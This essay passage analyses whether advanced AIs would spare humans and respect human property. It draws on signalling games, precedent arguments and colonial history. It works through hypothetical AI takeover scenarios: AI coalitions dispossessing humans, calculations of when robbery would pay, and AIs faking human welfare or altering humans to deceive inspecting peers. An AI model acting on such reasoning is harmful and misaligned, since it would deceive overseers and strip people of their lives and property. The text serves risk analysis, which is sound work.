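| What peers would conclude if an AI did it | The AI is ruthless | Nothing |

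Autor describes a similar equilibrium in hiring. Employers pay everyone the average wage and offer more only to workers with so much schooling that nobody chooses to get it. They never meet a highly educated worker, so they never learn whether their beliefs about such workers are right.

AIs would do very slightly better if their peers ignored how they treat humans, since each would save the billionth of its resources that it would otherwise use to treat them well. If the AIs could choose between the two equilibria together, that saving might be enough to make them choose the one where peers ignore it.

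A few AIs that spared humans out of conviction would upset this arrangement. If no other AIs did so, and these few were more trustworthy than average, sparing humans would be good evidence of trustworthiness, and others would give up a billionth of their resources to copy them. But the evidence would weaken as ruthless AIs joined in. Copying could stop once sparing humans was barely evidence of trustworthiness, and many AIs might still be wronging humans at that point.

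Bénabou and Tirole find that several social norms can be stable because what people infer from someone's conduct depends on what everyone else does. Avoiding stigma becomes the stronger motive when few people are selfish and there are few good excuses for not contributing. Humans would benefit most from a norm like this, where almost every AI spares them and any exception stands out. Humans would be less safe if AIs had plausible excuses, such as a war in which humans had supported the other side.

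### Can reasoning about unexpected acts settle the matter?

Which equilibrium holds depends on what peers would think if an AI did something no AI does. They can't work this out from experience, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, does not determine what to believe after an act that has zero probability (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 3*). This is why models of signalling often have many equilibria.

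Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, proposed several ways to rule out unreasonable beliefs. The best known is the *intuitive criterion*. According to *The Cho-Kreps Intuitive Criterion* (2017), a teaching handout, an equilibrium fails this test when some type would gain from an unexpected act if observers recognised its type, while no other type could gain from that act whatever observers believed.

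In Cho and Kreps's own example, a tough person prefers beer for breakfast and a weak person prefers quiche. A bully sees what they order and wants to fight only the weak. In one equilibrium, both types eat quiche. The bully leaves them alone because most people are tough, but he would fight anyone who ordered beer because he would assume they were weak. A weak person gets a payoff of 3 from eating quiche in peace and could get at most 2 from beer. Only a tough person could gain by switching, so the bully should conclude that anyone who orders beer is tough. Tough people will then order it, so this equilibrium fails the test, while the one in which both types drink beer passes.

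Unfortunately, the criterion doesn't help humans in the same way. In the equilibrium where nobody spares humans, a trustworthy AI that did spare them would gain if peers recognised it as trustworthy, because its benefit would double from 1/2,000 to 1/1,000. That meets the first part of the test. But a ruthless AI would gain just as much if peers mistook it for a trustworthy one, so the second part is not met and the equilibrium survives. The equilibrium where everyone spares humans also survives, because either type would gain by wronging humans if peers somehow took that as a sign of trustworthiness.

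Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, make a similar point about messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff. Tests like the intuitive criterion rely on some signals lowering one type's payoff more than another's, so they can't rule out any equilibrium when messages have no direct effect on payoffs. Sparing humans does lower the AI's payoff in this example, but by the same amount for both types.

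Wolitzky also sets out a stricter test called *D1*. Roughly, observers attribute an unexpected act to the type more easily tempted by it. An AI is tempted to spare humans if doing so raises peers' estimate of the probability that it is trustworthy by more than *c* / *V*. In the example, this threshold is one in a million for both types, so both equilibria pass D1 as well. But if a trustworthy AI gave up even slightly less than a ruthless one by sparing humans, peers would attribute kindness to trustworthy AIs and mistreatment to ruthless ones, and only the equilibrium that protects humans would pass.

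A small difference in the other direction would reverse the result. Trust might be worth twice as much to a ruthless AI, because it could cheat the peers who trusted it. Half as large a rise in trust would then be enough to tempt it to spare humans. Under D1, peers would attribute unexpected kindness to ruthless AIs and unexpected mistreatment to trustworthy ones, so only the equilibrium in which humans are not spared would pass. Real peers probably would not reason like this over differences of less than one in a million.

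Economists also have more general objections to these tests. Kreps and Sobel report the criticism that the tests take an equilibrium's payoffs as given when they are used to judge whether that equilibrium is believable. Wolitzky describes another, the "Stiglitz critique". The intuitive criterion treats an unexpected action as if the player had also given a speech explaining why only one type would take it. If players can give such speeches, the model should include them. In this case the speech would be useless anyway, because a ruthless AI could give the same one.

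It may be more realistic to ask how peers would form their expectations. Wolitzky mentions models in which players try unusual acts while still learning, and others find out from experience what those acts mean. Peers might learn to penalise mistreatment of humans if the first AIs to wrong humans also cheated other AIs, or to ignore it if those AIs turned out to be reliable partners.

### Could an AI fake human welfare?

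The argument so far assumes that peers can see what actually happened to humans. But an AI might kill the humans and broadcast recordings of thriving cities, or keep a few people alive who have been altered to say that they are happy. If such forgeries were easy to make and impossible to detect, real cities would earn no more trust than fake ones. Peers might still penalise an AI that showed them nothing, but then every AI would produce whatever convincing show was easiest. Trustworthy and ruthless AIs would still behave alike, but both would be producing only the appearance of human welfare, which would not protect any humans.

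Faking would have to be very safe to be worthwhile, however, because sparing humans takes so little. Suppose a forgery is free, peers accept it unless they catch it, and an AI caught faking loses the whole 1/2,000 that it gets from peers. If *q* is the chance of getting caught and *c* is what the AI saves by faking, faking pays only if

*q* / 2,000 < *c*.

With *c* at one billionth, the AI should fake only if the chance of getting caught is below two in a million. But that share of its resources would only keep humans alive. If giving them freedom and a good life took one ten-thousandth of its resources, the AI should fake whenever the chance of getting caught was below 20%. It is also much harder to check whether humans are free and happy than whether they are alive.

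Defenders of the character argument reply that an AI that treated humans well would want others to know it. It could keep lasting records and invite peers to inspect its conduct. Peers might then become suspicious of any AI that refused to do the same.

Inspection is the more convincing part of this reply. Peers who could choose whom to visit and when could deter faking even if they missed most forgeries, as long as they caught enough to make it too risky. Records are weaker evidence if the AI makes and stores them itself, because an AI able to fake a city can presumably fake records too. They would be more useful if other parties had held copies since before the AI could control every copy. But if the AI had altered humans so that they sincerely reported being happy, neither inspections nor records would help much unless inspectors knew what humans were like before.

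Peers also need a reason to check how an AI treats humans. Wolitzky describes a model by Denti (2021) in which observers must make an effort to find out what the other player did. If both types in the breakfast example always drank beer, the bully would learn nothing by checking, so he would stop, and weak people would go back to quiche. As the effort needed to check approaches zero, weak people order quiche less and less often, but some still do as long as checking takes any effort. In the same way, if every AI spared humans, peers would have no reason to check, and an AI could start to mistreat humans unnoticed. Humans would be safer if peers were already watching the AI for other reasons, such as fear of an attack, and would see how it treated humans without extra effort.

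## Would other AIs fear being the next to lose their property?

If other AIs hold property under the same law as humans, they have a selfish reason to defend that law. This precedent argument does not depend on what they think of a superintelligence's character.

Arguing for shared law in 2009, Hanson compared humans in an age of powerful robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills left to sell and need the locals to respect their savings, but it matters little to them whether the locals share their values. Hanson thought humans would be similarly safe if robots kept the peace with them under the same law that robots used among themselves. Humans could then live comfortably on their investments, even if robots did all the work and ran the world in ways humans found bizarre.

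Real retirees are a useful test of this idea, because everyone else could agree to kill them and share out their wealth. Hanson explains their safety partly by the difficulty of organising such a plan, which would be worth the effort only if the victims were rich enough. Retirees also live among everyone else, so they would hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it, and suggest another group to rob instead. But workers also love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. AIs may do neither, so they would need some other reason to think that what happened to humans could happen to them.

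### Why robbing a minority is risky

Grace at first found Hanson's claim unlikely, because she thought laws would protect humans only while AIs were about as weak as humans. She partly changed her mind after considering what law does for a large group. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until a stronger one forms. She describes law as a commitment by nearly everyone to side with whoever is under attack, so anyone who preys on the weak faces a much stronger majority. By this standard, a majority that voted to allow theft from one minority would be breaking the law, even if it followed every procedure.

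Anyone who wants to break this commitment has to recruit a new majority in secret, since those who hear of the plan can report it and may face punishment for keeping quiet. Each new recruit makes discovery more likely. A successful robbery would also make a second one easier, so plotters who fear losing their own property next have good reason to stay out. Others may feel sure that they would always be on the winning side, but they still need a majority.

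None of this requires the majority to like the minority or need its help. Humans' weakness doesn't matter either, as long as enough powerful agents uphold the law. The number of powerful agents matters more, because three AIs that together held as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover much more easily than millions of AIs with the same combined power.

Grace was less sure how much of the present peace depends on human compassion. She considered groups that most people wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. They sometimes fare terribly, but she thought they usually fare much better than they would without law. This is weak evidence, since she had not studied the question closely and it is easy to rob a minority under the guise of justice.

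### Alaska and the obsolete AIs

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take everything Alaskans own, which he values at roughly $1 trillion. They could amend the Constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. Other Americans care about Alaskans to some extent, but Assadi thinks the main reason is that everyone would then fear for their own property. People would also find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

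His historical example is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, seized crops from peasants and banned private trade between 1918 and 1921. He told Daniel Filan, in episode 48 of Filan's podcast AXRP, that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so it is hard to tell how much of the collapse the policy caused. The Bolsheviks also attacked nearly everyone's property at once, so their failure suggests what happens when all owners are afraid, but not whether robbing one minority would frighten the rest.

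Assadi also responds to Grace's worry about compassion. He notes that hunter-gatherers tolerate private property much less than any large modern society does. A skilled hunter who won't share his kill may be ridiculed, then ostracized, and sometimes murdered. Assadi concludes that property rights come from the need to coordinate, not from human instinct. If so, AIs could value property rights without sharing any human instincts.

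Some defenders of AI property rights rely on trade instead. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Humans and AIs would then gain more from trading indefinitely than from a war that ended the trade. This works as long as AIs have a use for human labour, which they could have even after they surpass humans at every task. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still does better to pay an accountant $300, because the half-hour is worth $500 to her. An AI short of computer chips might likewise pay humans to look after its servers and keep its chips for more valuable work. But if it were short of energy, which humans also need, it would do better to take the energy and let humans starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would do little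 good once AIs had no use for human labour.

Assadi wants an argument that still works after that point. He assumes that humans may do no work and live off land, shares and other investments. AIs would leave human property alone because they want all property to be secure, just as the other states would have reason to leave Alaska alone even if they had no use for Alaskan workers.

Assadi described to Filan a world with three kinds of AI to explain why an AI would see its own future in the fate of humans. The As are the weakest, the Bs are in the middle, and the Cs are the most capable. All three do useful work, and humans do none. If the Bs and Cs helped to rob humans, the As would see that they were now the weakest group. Even if they were still useful, they could expect better AIs to replace them one day, as AIs had replaced humans. They would then be idle owners of old wealth in a society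 that had already decided it could rob idle owners. Fear of becoming obsolete would therefore give the As a reason to oppose the robbery, just as expecting to grow old gives workers a reason to oppose robbing retirees.

The argument also assumes that AIs have property to lose, but under current law companies own their AIs. Assadi therefore wants AIs with lasting goals to have the right to earn wages and hold property.

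### When would robbing humans pay?

An AI that cared only about its own wealth would compare its share of the property taken from humans with the added risk of losing what it already owned. Suppose humans own 10 of the world's 100 units of property, and ten equally powerful AIs own 9 each. If the AIs take everything from humans and divide it equally, each will have 10.

Suppose also that each AI already has a 1% chance every year of losing everything to a coalition of the others. On average, it would keep its nine units for 100 years, or 900 unit-years. If robbing humans raised the yearly risk to 1.5%, the AI would have 10 units but could expect to keep them for only about 67 years, or 667 unit-years, so it would be better off leaving humans alone. If the risk rose only to 1.05%, the AI could expect to keep its 10 units for about 95 years, or 952 unit-years, so it would be better off robbing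 humans.

In general, let *h* be the share of all property that humans own, *r* the yearly risk before the robbery and *r*′ the yearly risk afterwards. Robbing humans pays only if

*r*′ < *r* / (1 − *h*).

The table shows how much risk an AI would accept if it started from 1% a year.

| Share of property that humans own | Growth in each AI's property after the robbery | Highest yearly risk at which robbery pays |
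|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 2% |
| 10% | 11% | 1.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.001% |

The share that humans own therefore matters a great deal, and the two sides imagine very different shares. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, Yudkowsky and Soares picture humans who still claim almost everything on Earth. They compare this to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice and require the human residents to obey them. They predict that the residents would end up with nearly all the power, even though nobody could say when or how. That is the situation in the first row, where the AIs would accept ten times the original risk. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property just by earning and investing more than humans. That is closer to the last row, where even a tiny added risk would outweigh what the AIs would gain by taking human property.

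Fear of setting a precedent would therefore protect humans least in the early years, when they still owned most things and AIs had only just become strong enough to take them. But human labour would be most likely to be useful in those years, so the gains from trade that Salib and Goldstein describe could protect humans then. Fear of precedent could protect them later, once they no longer worked and owned relatively little.

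Damage to the economy would make robbery even less attractive. Suppose humans owned 10% of everything, and investors' fear after the robbery made all property produce 10% less. Each AI would go from nine units to ten but earn the same income as before, so it would gain nothing even if its own risk stayed the same. Impatience would make robbery more attractive. An AI that discounted future income by 9% a year would accept a yearly risk of slightly more than 2% in the third row, compared with 1.11% for a patient one.

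The calculation shows whether AIs would want the robbery to happen, not whether a single AI would join in. Once a majority has begun to rob humans, one AI cannot prevent the precedent by refusing its share. It would be as likely as the others to lose its own property later, and it would have gained less. So AIs that fear the precedent would have to stop the robbery before it began, by exposing plotters and siding with humans, as in Grace's account of law.

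Filan raised a related problem. Suppose each AI has a 0.5% chance of deciding to take something from humans, and the first theft gives the rest less reason to hold back. With 20 independent AIs, the chance that at least one of them starts is almost 10%. With 200 it is 63%. Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was possible and found it somewhat concerning, but he suggested that AIs might police one another because a thief would endanger everyone's property. Such policing seems plausible if the thief acts alone and the others have time to respond. It would not help much if many of them had been waiting for someone else to go first.

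### Would the robbery stop with humans?

How much the risk rises depends on whom AIs expect to be robbed next. In game theory, a *focal point* is an outcome or boundary that agents coordinate on because each expects the others to choose it. If everyone expected the robbery to stop at the same boundary, an AI on the safe side could take its share without fear of being next.

Filan suggested to Assadi that AIs could decide whom to rob based on usefulness. They would rob humans, who would produce nothing, but not any AI that still did some work. Robbing those AIs would discourage useful work, whereas robbing humans would not.

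Assadi replied that the As will not be useful forever. Using the numbers above, suppose humans own 10% of everything and AIs adopt a rule that idle owners lose their property. An AI certain to remain useful forever gains 11% and faces no new risk, so Filan is right about it. An AI that expects to become obsolete will lose everything when it does, so it would gain from the rule only if it expected to stay useful for about 230 years. If humans owned 90% of everything, slightly over ten years would be enough, because there would be much more property to take.

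The most capable AIs might never expect to become obsolete. Filan imagined that they did 60% of all work and weaker AIs did the rest. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if humans were robbed. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could then kill the weaker ones too and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas an army that conquered Alaska could not copy itself. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could wreck their own data centres before losing them. He added that the economy might always need small, cheap AIs for simple work, in which case the victors would have to build replacements.

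These replies explain why the best AIs would hesitate to rob the weaker AIs. The prospect of a strike protects humans less directly, because the weaker AIs would strike only if they took the humans' fate as a warning. The best AIs could try to reassure the weaker AIs with a promise or a share of what humans had owned.

The obvious difference between humans and AIs might make such a promise easier to believe. Grace warned that a clear division in society weakens both of the protections she had described. Plotters would no longer have to recruit a majority in secret if every AI already expected the others to side with AIs. AIs would also have less reason to expect a second robbery if no other division in society was as clear. In the example where humans own 10%, this might keep the yearly risk at 1.05% rather than letting it rise to 1.5%.

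Assadi doubts that AIs against humans is such a natural division. He argues that most possible divisions of the world never lead to war, and that future coalitions could as easily include both humans and AIs, or set some AIs against others. He also warns that the line between those who are targeted and those who are spared may move. Martin Niemöller, the German pastor who wrote "First they came", had supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews as he understood the term. He turned against the regime when it targeted Christians with recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. His case shows that a line can move after people have accepted it, but not how often this happens, and AIs that robbed humans for their property might stop more readily than a regime driven by ideology.

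People could make the line between humans and AIs less clear. *Seek Peace, Not Values*, another of Hanson's posts, recommends that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both. It also recommends keeping the peace through shared institutions, with as few formal differences in treatment as possible. Grace thought a vast range of robots and human-robot mixtures would help for the same reason, and that separate laws for the two groups would be a terrible idea. Assadi adds that denying AIs all rights would give them a common cause against humans.

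If humans and AIs shared courts and companies, it would be harder to tell whose side everyone was on. But humans would still need food, air and a narrow range of temperatures, and most AIs would not. A group of AIs could use that biological difference as a dividing line that everyone could recognise, unless enough humans had become partly or wholly digital.

### Could the audience be accomplices?

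Yudkowsky and Soares expect that all AIs would prefer to divide human property among themselves. If so, the AIs that were supposed to punish the robbery would take part in it. *On Owning Galaxies* also doubts that property law among AIs would cover humans, who "wouldn't be parties to their agreements".

A new agreement of this kind would have to solve some problems that the old law had already solved. The AIs would need to settle who got what, and each would have an incentive to exaggerate its strength to claim more. They would also need some assurance that the strongest would not later take the others' shares. Assadi notes that private information and the difficulty of making binding promises can prevent deals even between perfectly rational parties. He expects AIs to handle these problems better than humans do, perhaps by jointly building an AI to enforce their treaties, but not to escape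 them completely. If AIs could make binding promises reliably, they could rob humans, agree to stop there and have little to fear from the precedent.

Assadi also rejects the idea that humans would fall outside the law just because AIs were far more sophisticated. A man selling ice cream on a beach knows far less than Amazon about contracts and organisation, but Amazon does not take his stock. Filan wondered whether the gap between AIs and humans would be more like the one between humans and ants. Assadi, borrowing an example from Grace, answered that people would gladly pay ants to clean the insides of pipes if ants could understand the offer. Humans can understand property and trade, so he thinks they could keep the rights they understand, even if AIs made arrangements among themselves that no human could follow.

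The ice cream seller is a weaker example than he seems, though, because a government much stronger than Amazon protects him, and its officials are humans like him. If companies like Amazon were the government, his safety would depend on whether they needed a rule that happened to cover him. Assadi believes they would, as long as the seller and the companies had started out under the same system of property. Yudkowsky and Soares think the companies would write a new one.

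AIs might also take human property in ways that set a less alarming precedent. *On Owning Galaxies* suggests that an advanced AI could get people to sign legally binding contracts giving away everything they owned. Other AIs would have little reason to fear the same trick if they could read a contract as well as the AI that wrote it. They might even think the transfers upheld property rights, since the owners had signed them. Alternatively, a majority of AIs could tax land so heavily that humans could no longer afford to live on it. That would worry AIs that owned land, but not those whose wealth took other forms. Grace would count such a tax as a breach of law if its purpose was to strip a minority of its property, but the AIs might disagree.

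### Do humans spare pigs for fear of AIs?

Assadi's argument depends on AIs expecting that stronger AIs will one day have power over them. Filan pointed out that humans are already in this position, since they kill weaker animals such as pigs while building AIs that may become much stronger than humans. If fear of setting a bad precedent were such a powerful deterrent, people should be sparing pigs so that AIs would later spare people, but evidently most are not.

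Assadi replied that most people have never considered how future AIs might judge them. An AI could hardly avoid the thought, because it would know from the start that later AIs were coming. Filan answered that even people who work on the dangers of AI have not given up meat in large numbers. His impression was that vegetarians were more common among them than in the general population, but still a minority. These are the people who should feel the deterrent most. Assadi, who had thought about AI risk since 2020, said the argument was perhaps a reason for him to become vegetarian again.

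He also argued that pigs are not part of any system of mutual restraint. Animals kill one another, and some kill humans, so people who eat pork are not breaking a rule that pigs kept. Humans and AIs, by contrast, could both be respecting property rules when AIs became the stronger side. Filan objected that the original argument did not depend on the weaker party's behaviour. AIs were supposed to respect humans because they feared stronger AIs, and humans could respect pigs for the same reason, whether or not pigs respected humans.

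Filan's objection is fair against the argument from fear alone. But reciprocity affects how a later AI would interpret the precedent. If humans broke the rules first, for instance by attacking AIs, the AIs could rob them and still believe that peaceful owners were safe. Assadi agreed that he was not at all optimistic about humans in that case. But if humans had kept every rule and lost everything anyway, no owner could feel safe just because it was peaceful.

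Fear of later AIs would also stop motivating restraint if AIs knew which generation would be the last, much as cooperation breaks down in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. Suppose AIs knew that nothing would ever surpass the tenth generation. The tenth could rob the ninth without fearing a successor. The ninth would expect to be robbed however well it had treated the eighth, so it would have no reason to set a good example, and the same reasoning would apply all the way back to the generation that first had power over humans. For the fear to work, each generation has to believe that its own restraint will make its successors more likely to show restraint.

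Filan raised the possibility that AIs would eventually exhaust every improvement that physics allows. Assadi thought this was far away, and that changes in society might make even a perfectly designed AI obsolete. His example was a fad for rubber bracelets shaped like animals. When fashion moves on to another kind, the AIs best at making the old ones may not be the best at making the new ones. AIs that could not tell whether they were the last generation would have reason to be careful. The strongest generation might also need the others' labour, which would give it a reason for restraint even if it had no successor.

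### Reputation among a few, law among many

In an earlier interview, episode *44*, Filan had put the case for reputation to Salib. Suing a company often costs more than is at stake, but customers can warn one another, and companies know it. Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal, but said that it builds on law and is more reliable among people who know each other or expect to keep dealing with each other. A buyer might pay a stranger on Amazon $6,000 for a home battery partly because of the seller's ratings and partly because he could sue if it never arrived.

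Salib mentioned *Order Without Law*, a 1991 book in which the legal scholar Robert Ellickson describes how neighbours settle disputes through informal norms. Such systems tend to be small, with the same people dealing with one another repeatedly. Salib and Goldstein expect an economy of advanced AIs to involve complicated transactions between huge numbers of parties who often have never dealt with each other before. They think it would need formal law even more than the human economy does.

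The fear of precedent should protect humans better when many AIs are watching, even though reputation works best among a few. A handful of superintelligences that dealt with one another constantly might need no general rule of property, because each could remember who had cheated it. Robbing humans would not disturb their arrangements. Millions of AIs that mostly dealt with strangers would rely on rules that protected every owner, and more of them would have reason to worry if humans were made an exception. They would also find it harder to plot in secret.

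Someone still has to enforce the law against AIs that break it. Salib pointed out that a contract in which AIs promise not to destroy humanity would be worthless, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a breach. He and Goldstein instead rely on small contracts that a working court can enforce. If AIs conspired to rob humans, only other AIs would be strong enough to stop them, and those AIs would have to decide that defending the law was worth a fight.

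Other AIs would be most likely to fear losing their property next in the world Assadi describes, where many AIs of different abilities own property under the same laws as humans, expect to become obsolete and already hold most of the wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction is more likely if a few AIs hold most of the power, can trust one another to stop after robbing humans, and reach that point while humans still own most of the Earth. Assadi told Filan that the risk of human extinction or something similar would be about 5% to 10% if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice as high if they did not. He thought much of the remaining risk came from a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group, outgrowing the rest of the economy so quickly that it no longer needed anyone else's trust.

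## Did strong states lose the trust of other states by betraying weaker peoples?

Both sides of the debate about AIs cite colonial history. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that European powers made treaties with Native Americans and broke some of them once the tribes could no longer resist. Fear for their reputation did not stop these powers, because their reputation was already blemished and they expected no future dealings in which the betrayal would hurt them. Assadi argues that the removal of the Cherokee, one of the best-known betrayals, was a mistake even by selfish standards, because it gave other tribes reason to distrust the United States.

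Both claims could be true, because they concern different audiences. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking mainly of other Western powers, and Assadi is thinking of other Native nations.

### How Europe reacted to the removal of the Cherokee

The Cherokee had treaties with the United States dating back to 1785. In the late 1820s Georgia extended its own laws over their land, and President Andrew Jackson told them to submit or move west of the Mississippi. Congress funded the move in the Indian Removal Act of 1830, with a proviso, quoted in *Removal of the Cherokee Indians*, that the act did not authorise "the violation of any existing treaty". But in 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed away the land against the wishes of most of the nation, and in 1838 soldiers forced out those who had stayed. Thousands died in the removal. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indian Removal Act*,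 the government drove as many as 100,000 Native Americans west over two decades.

Some Americans expected Europe to care about Indian removal. Edward Everett warned Congress in *Mr. Everett, of Massachusetts, on the Bill for Removing the Indians* (1830) that excuses good enough for Americans would not satisfy "the severe judgment of enlightened Europe". In *English Opinion* (1830), the Cherokee nation's newspaper, the *Cherokee Phoenix*, reprinted an article from a religious periodical in London. The article called the policy "inequitable and cruel" and expected God to curse the aggressors, but it did not ask Britain to do anything.

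Investors helped pay for the removals. According to the historians Robert Lee and Claudio Saunt, bankers in the northeastern states and abroad were essential to the process, and the northern bankers never commented on the morality of their investments. European lenders did not shun the state governments either. Between 1836 and 1838, while the removals were under way, American states took on debts equal to the combined national debts of Russia, Prussia and the Netherlands (Solman and Roberts, 2013, *Obama Says We Must Never Default*).

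Europeans turned against American borrowers only when the borrowers stopped paying. Nine state and territorial governments defaulted between 1841 and 1843. London clubs barred Americans, and newspapers mocked them. When the federal government tried to borrow in 1842, the banker James de Rothschild told its agents that they could not borrow "a dollar, not a dollar", even though the federal government had paid off its own debt a few years earlier.

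Everett, by then the American minister in London, advised the government's envoy, William Robinson, who described the failure in *Report of the Commissioner Sent to Europe to Negotiate a Loan*. Robinson decided that the leading bankers did not really distrust the federal government. They offered to lend it a large sum at 3% if it would take over some of the states' debts, and he concluded that they were refusing the loan to force it to accept. Ordinary investors, though, could not tell the states from the federal government, so some of the distrust was real. Neither Robinson's report nor the bankers' letter enclosed with it mentions the Cherokee.

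Lenders care more about debts than about Indian treaties, but the British government also had to decide how far to trust an American promise about land. In August 1842, it signed a treaty settling much of the border between the United States and Canada, only four years after the US army marched the Cherokee off land that treaties had guaranteed to them.

The simplest explanation is that the betrayal surprised no one in London. In the earlier model with three types of deal-keeper, a betrayal lowers trust only if observers had thought the betrayer might keep its promises to the powerless. European governments had colonies and knew how their rivals behaved in theirs.

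### How other Native nations reacted

Native leaders had long learned from one another's losses. Everett quoted a Tennessee historian's account of a speech by the Cherokee chief Oconostota in 1775. The chief said that whole nations had melted away before the settlers "like balls of snow before the sun", and that each sale of land would lead to a demand for more. He urged the Cherokee to run any risk rather than give up more territory, but the sale went ahead.

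According to Everett, the large southern tribes had decided by the 1820s to sell no more land. This supports Assadi's view that a record of taking makes later negotiation harder. But a stronger party can then stop relying on negotiation, as Georgia and its neighbours did when they passed laws the tribes could not live under. Members of the Choctaw council met to discuss Mississippi's laws and concluded that the president would not help them and that they had to leave.

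The Creeks and the Seminoles fought, and the Seminoles held out in Florida for years in an expensive war. But both were resisting their own removal, and the Seminole war began in 1835, three years before the army removed the Cherokee. Their resistance is therefore poor evidence that the treatment of the Cherokee frightened third parties.

In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi tells Filan that tribes further west "would not do business with the United States and would fight to the death". The claim is wrong as stated. Oman (2002) describes a government commission that signed treaties with the Kiowa, Comanche, Cheyenne, Arapaho, Crow, Navajo, Shoshone and several Lakota groups in 1867 and 1868, about thirty years after the Cherokee removal. These nations may have deeply distrusted the United States and signed because their alternatives were worse.

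A weaker form of the claim, that the betrayal made negotiations harder and wars costlier, is plausible but unproven. Assadi offers no evidence that western leaders had the Cherokee in mind, and those leaders had many grievances of their own. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs reported that one Cheyenne war probably cost at least $40 million. According to the report, the fighting began when a settler accused the Cheyenne of stealing his livestock and soldiers then tried to disarm some of them. Congress had told the Indian Peace Commission, which negotiated the treaties of 1867 and 1868, to find out why tribes were fighting, and the commission blamed the government's injustice toward them. That suggests broken promises were expensive, but mostly because the people who suffered from them fought back. Humans could not count on being able to fight back against a superintelligence.

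Even the policy that Assadi thinks would have kept the tribes' trust would still have taken most of their land. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to adopt modern farming, which Assadi estimates would have let them live on perhaps a tenth of their land. They would have given up the rest in what he calls a "semi-coerced sale". Assadi told Filan that this was economically rational, though he did not say it was just. An AI that wanted to keep its reputation might similarly let humans survive and keep some of what they own, but on terms they could not refuse.

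### The "standard of civilization"

European powers overlooked one another's treatment of colonised peoples, and their lawyers developed a doctrine that excused it. Under the nineteenth-century "standard of civilization", only states with European-style government and law had full rights in international law. In a well-known version from the 1880s, the Scottish jurist James Lorimer divided humanity into three groups. He held that civilised peoples were entitled to full political recognition, barbarous peoples to partial political recognition, and savage peoples only to recognition as human beings.

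In 1814, Britain and the United States were negotiating at Ghent to end their war, in which many Native nations had fought on Britain's side. The British accused the Americans of treating these nations as subjects who lived on their land only by permission, and of threatening their "final extinction". The American envoys, whose reply Everett read to Congress, answered that Britain had always claimed the same right. They also cited a writer on the law of nations who held that colonists could lawfully settle in America whatever rights "uncivilized" tribes claimed. They said the United States bought land by treaty out of generosity. Britain had raised the subject while the tribes were useful allies, and did little for them after the peace.

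Everett noticed the same pattern in his own country's conduct. He reminded Congress that when Spain had used the southern tribes as allies against the United States, Americans had been glad to have treaties with the tribes and had needed them to keep their word. By 1830 Spain had gone and the treaties were an obstacle. The United States had been selective about which agreements it kept, and other powers could see this and still expect it to keep those it had made with them.

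The standard gave the powers a focal point. Because they all drew the boundary in roughly the same place, each could take land from peoples outside it without alarming the others. Every colonial power also had an interest in leaving the boundary there, since a government that condemned a rival's conquests invited questions about its own. Similarly, AIs that had each dispossessed their makers would share a reason not to treat dispossession as a sign of bad character.

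Outsiders could sometimes become members. Western governments had forced Japan to exempt their citizens from Japanese courts, but gave up this privilege in 1899, after Japan had rewritten its laws and defeated China in a war. Japan earned better treatment by becoming stronger and more like the members. Humans facing a superintelligence could not become much stronger or more like it without changing themselves a great deal.

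### The Congo Free State

Outside powers did react in one famous case, the Congo Free State. In 1885 they recognised King Leopold II of Belgium as the personal ruler of this vast territory in central Africa. That year's Berlin Act required free trade in the Congo basin and committed the powers there to protecting its inhabitants. Leopold instead claimed the rubber and ivory for his state and its favoured companies. His agents took hostages and killed and mutilated people to make villagers collect rubber. The death toll may have run into the millions.

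Missionaries sent home reports and photographs of the abuses. In Britain, the journalist E. D. Morel, who had worked for a shipping company in the Congo trade, noticed that ships brought back valuable cargoes but took out mostly guns and ammunition, a sign that the rubber was not being paid for. The House of Commons called for action in 1903, and the consul Roger Casement confirmed the abuses the following year. After years of British and American pressure, and growing criticism at home, Belgium took the territory from its king in 1908. Britain withheld recognition of the change until 1913 to make sure that reforms followed.

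Three motives could explain this reaction. One was clearly moral outrage, since the campaign drew large crowds who had no money at stake. Another was commercial interest, because Leopold's monopolies had shut out Liverpool merchants, some of whom supported Morel. The character argument depends on the third, fear that Leopold would also break his word to other powers, but evidence for it is the hardest to find.

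Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, suggest a way to tell distrust from pressure. A government that has lost trust in another cuts back cooperation where it has most to lose from another breach, while one that wants to force a change of behaviour cuts back where this will hurt the offender most. By this test, the bankers of 1842 were mostly applying pressure, as Robinson thought. So was Britain when it withheld recognition, since Belgium wanted recognition and Britain lost little by refusing it. There is little sign that Britain became warier of its own agreements with Belgium, and in 1914 it went to war over a treaty guaranteeing Belgian neutrality. However, Leopold had ruled the Congo separately from Belgium, so distrust of him need not have spread to his country.

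The promise that gave Britain legal grounds to complain was also one Leopold had made to other powers. His agents had collected hundreds of treaties from Congolese chiefs, but no government threatened him for cheating them. The Berlin Act mattered because it made the treatment of the Congolese an obligation between states. Even then, Leopold kept control for more than twenty years, and the powers then handed the territory to Belgium rather than to the people who lived there.

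Between 1904 and 1908, German forces in South-West Africa, now Namibia, killed most of the Herero and about half of the Nama. Other governments knew a good deal about this, but no comparable campaign followed. Britain published a detailed official report on German abuses only in 1918, when it wanted to keep Germany from getting its colonies back.

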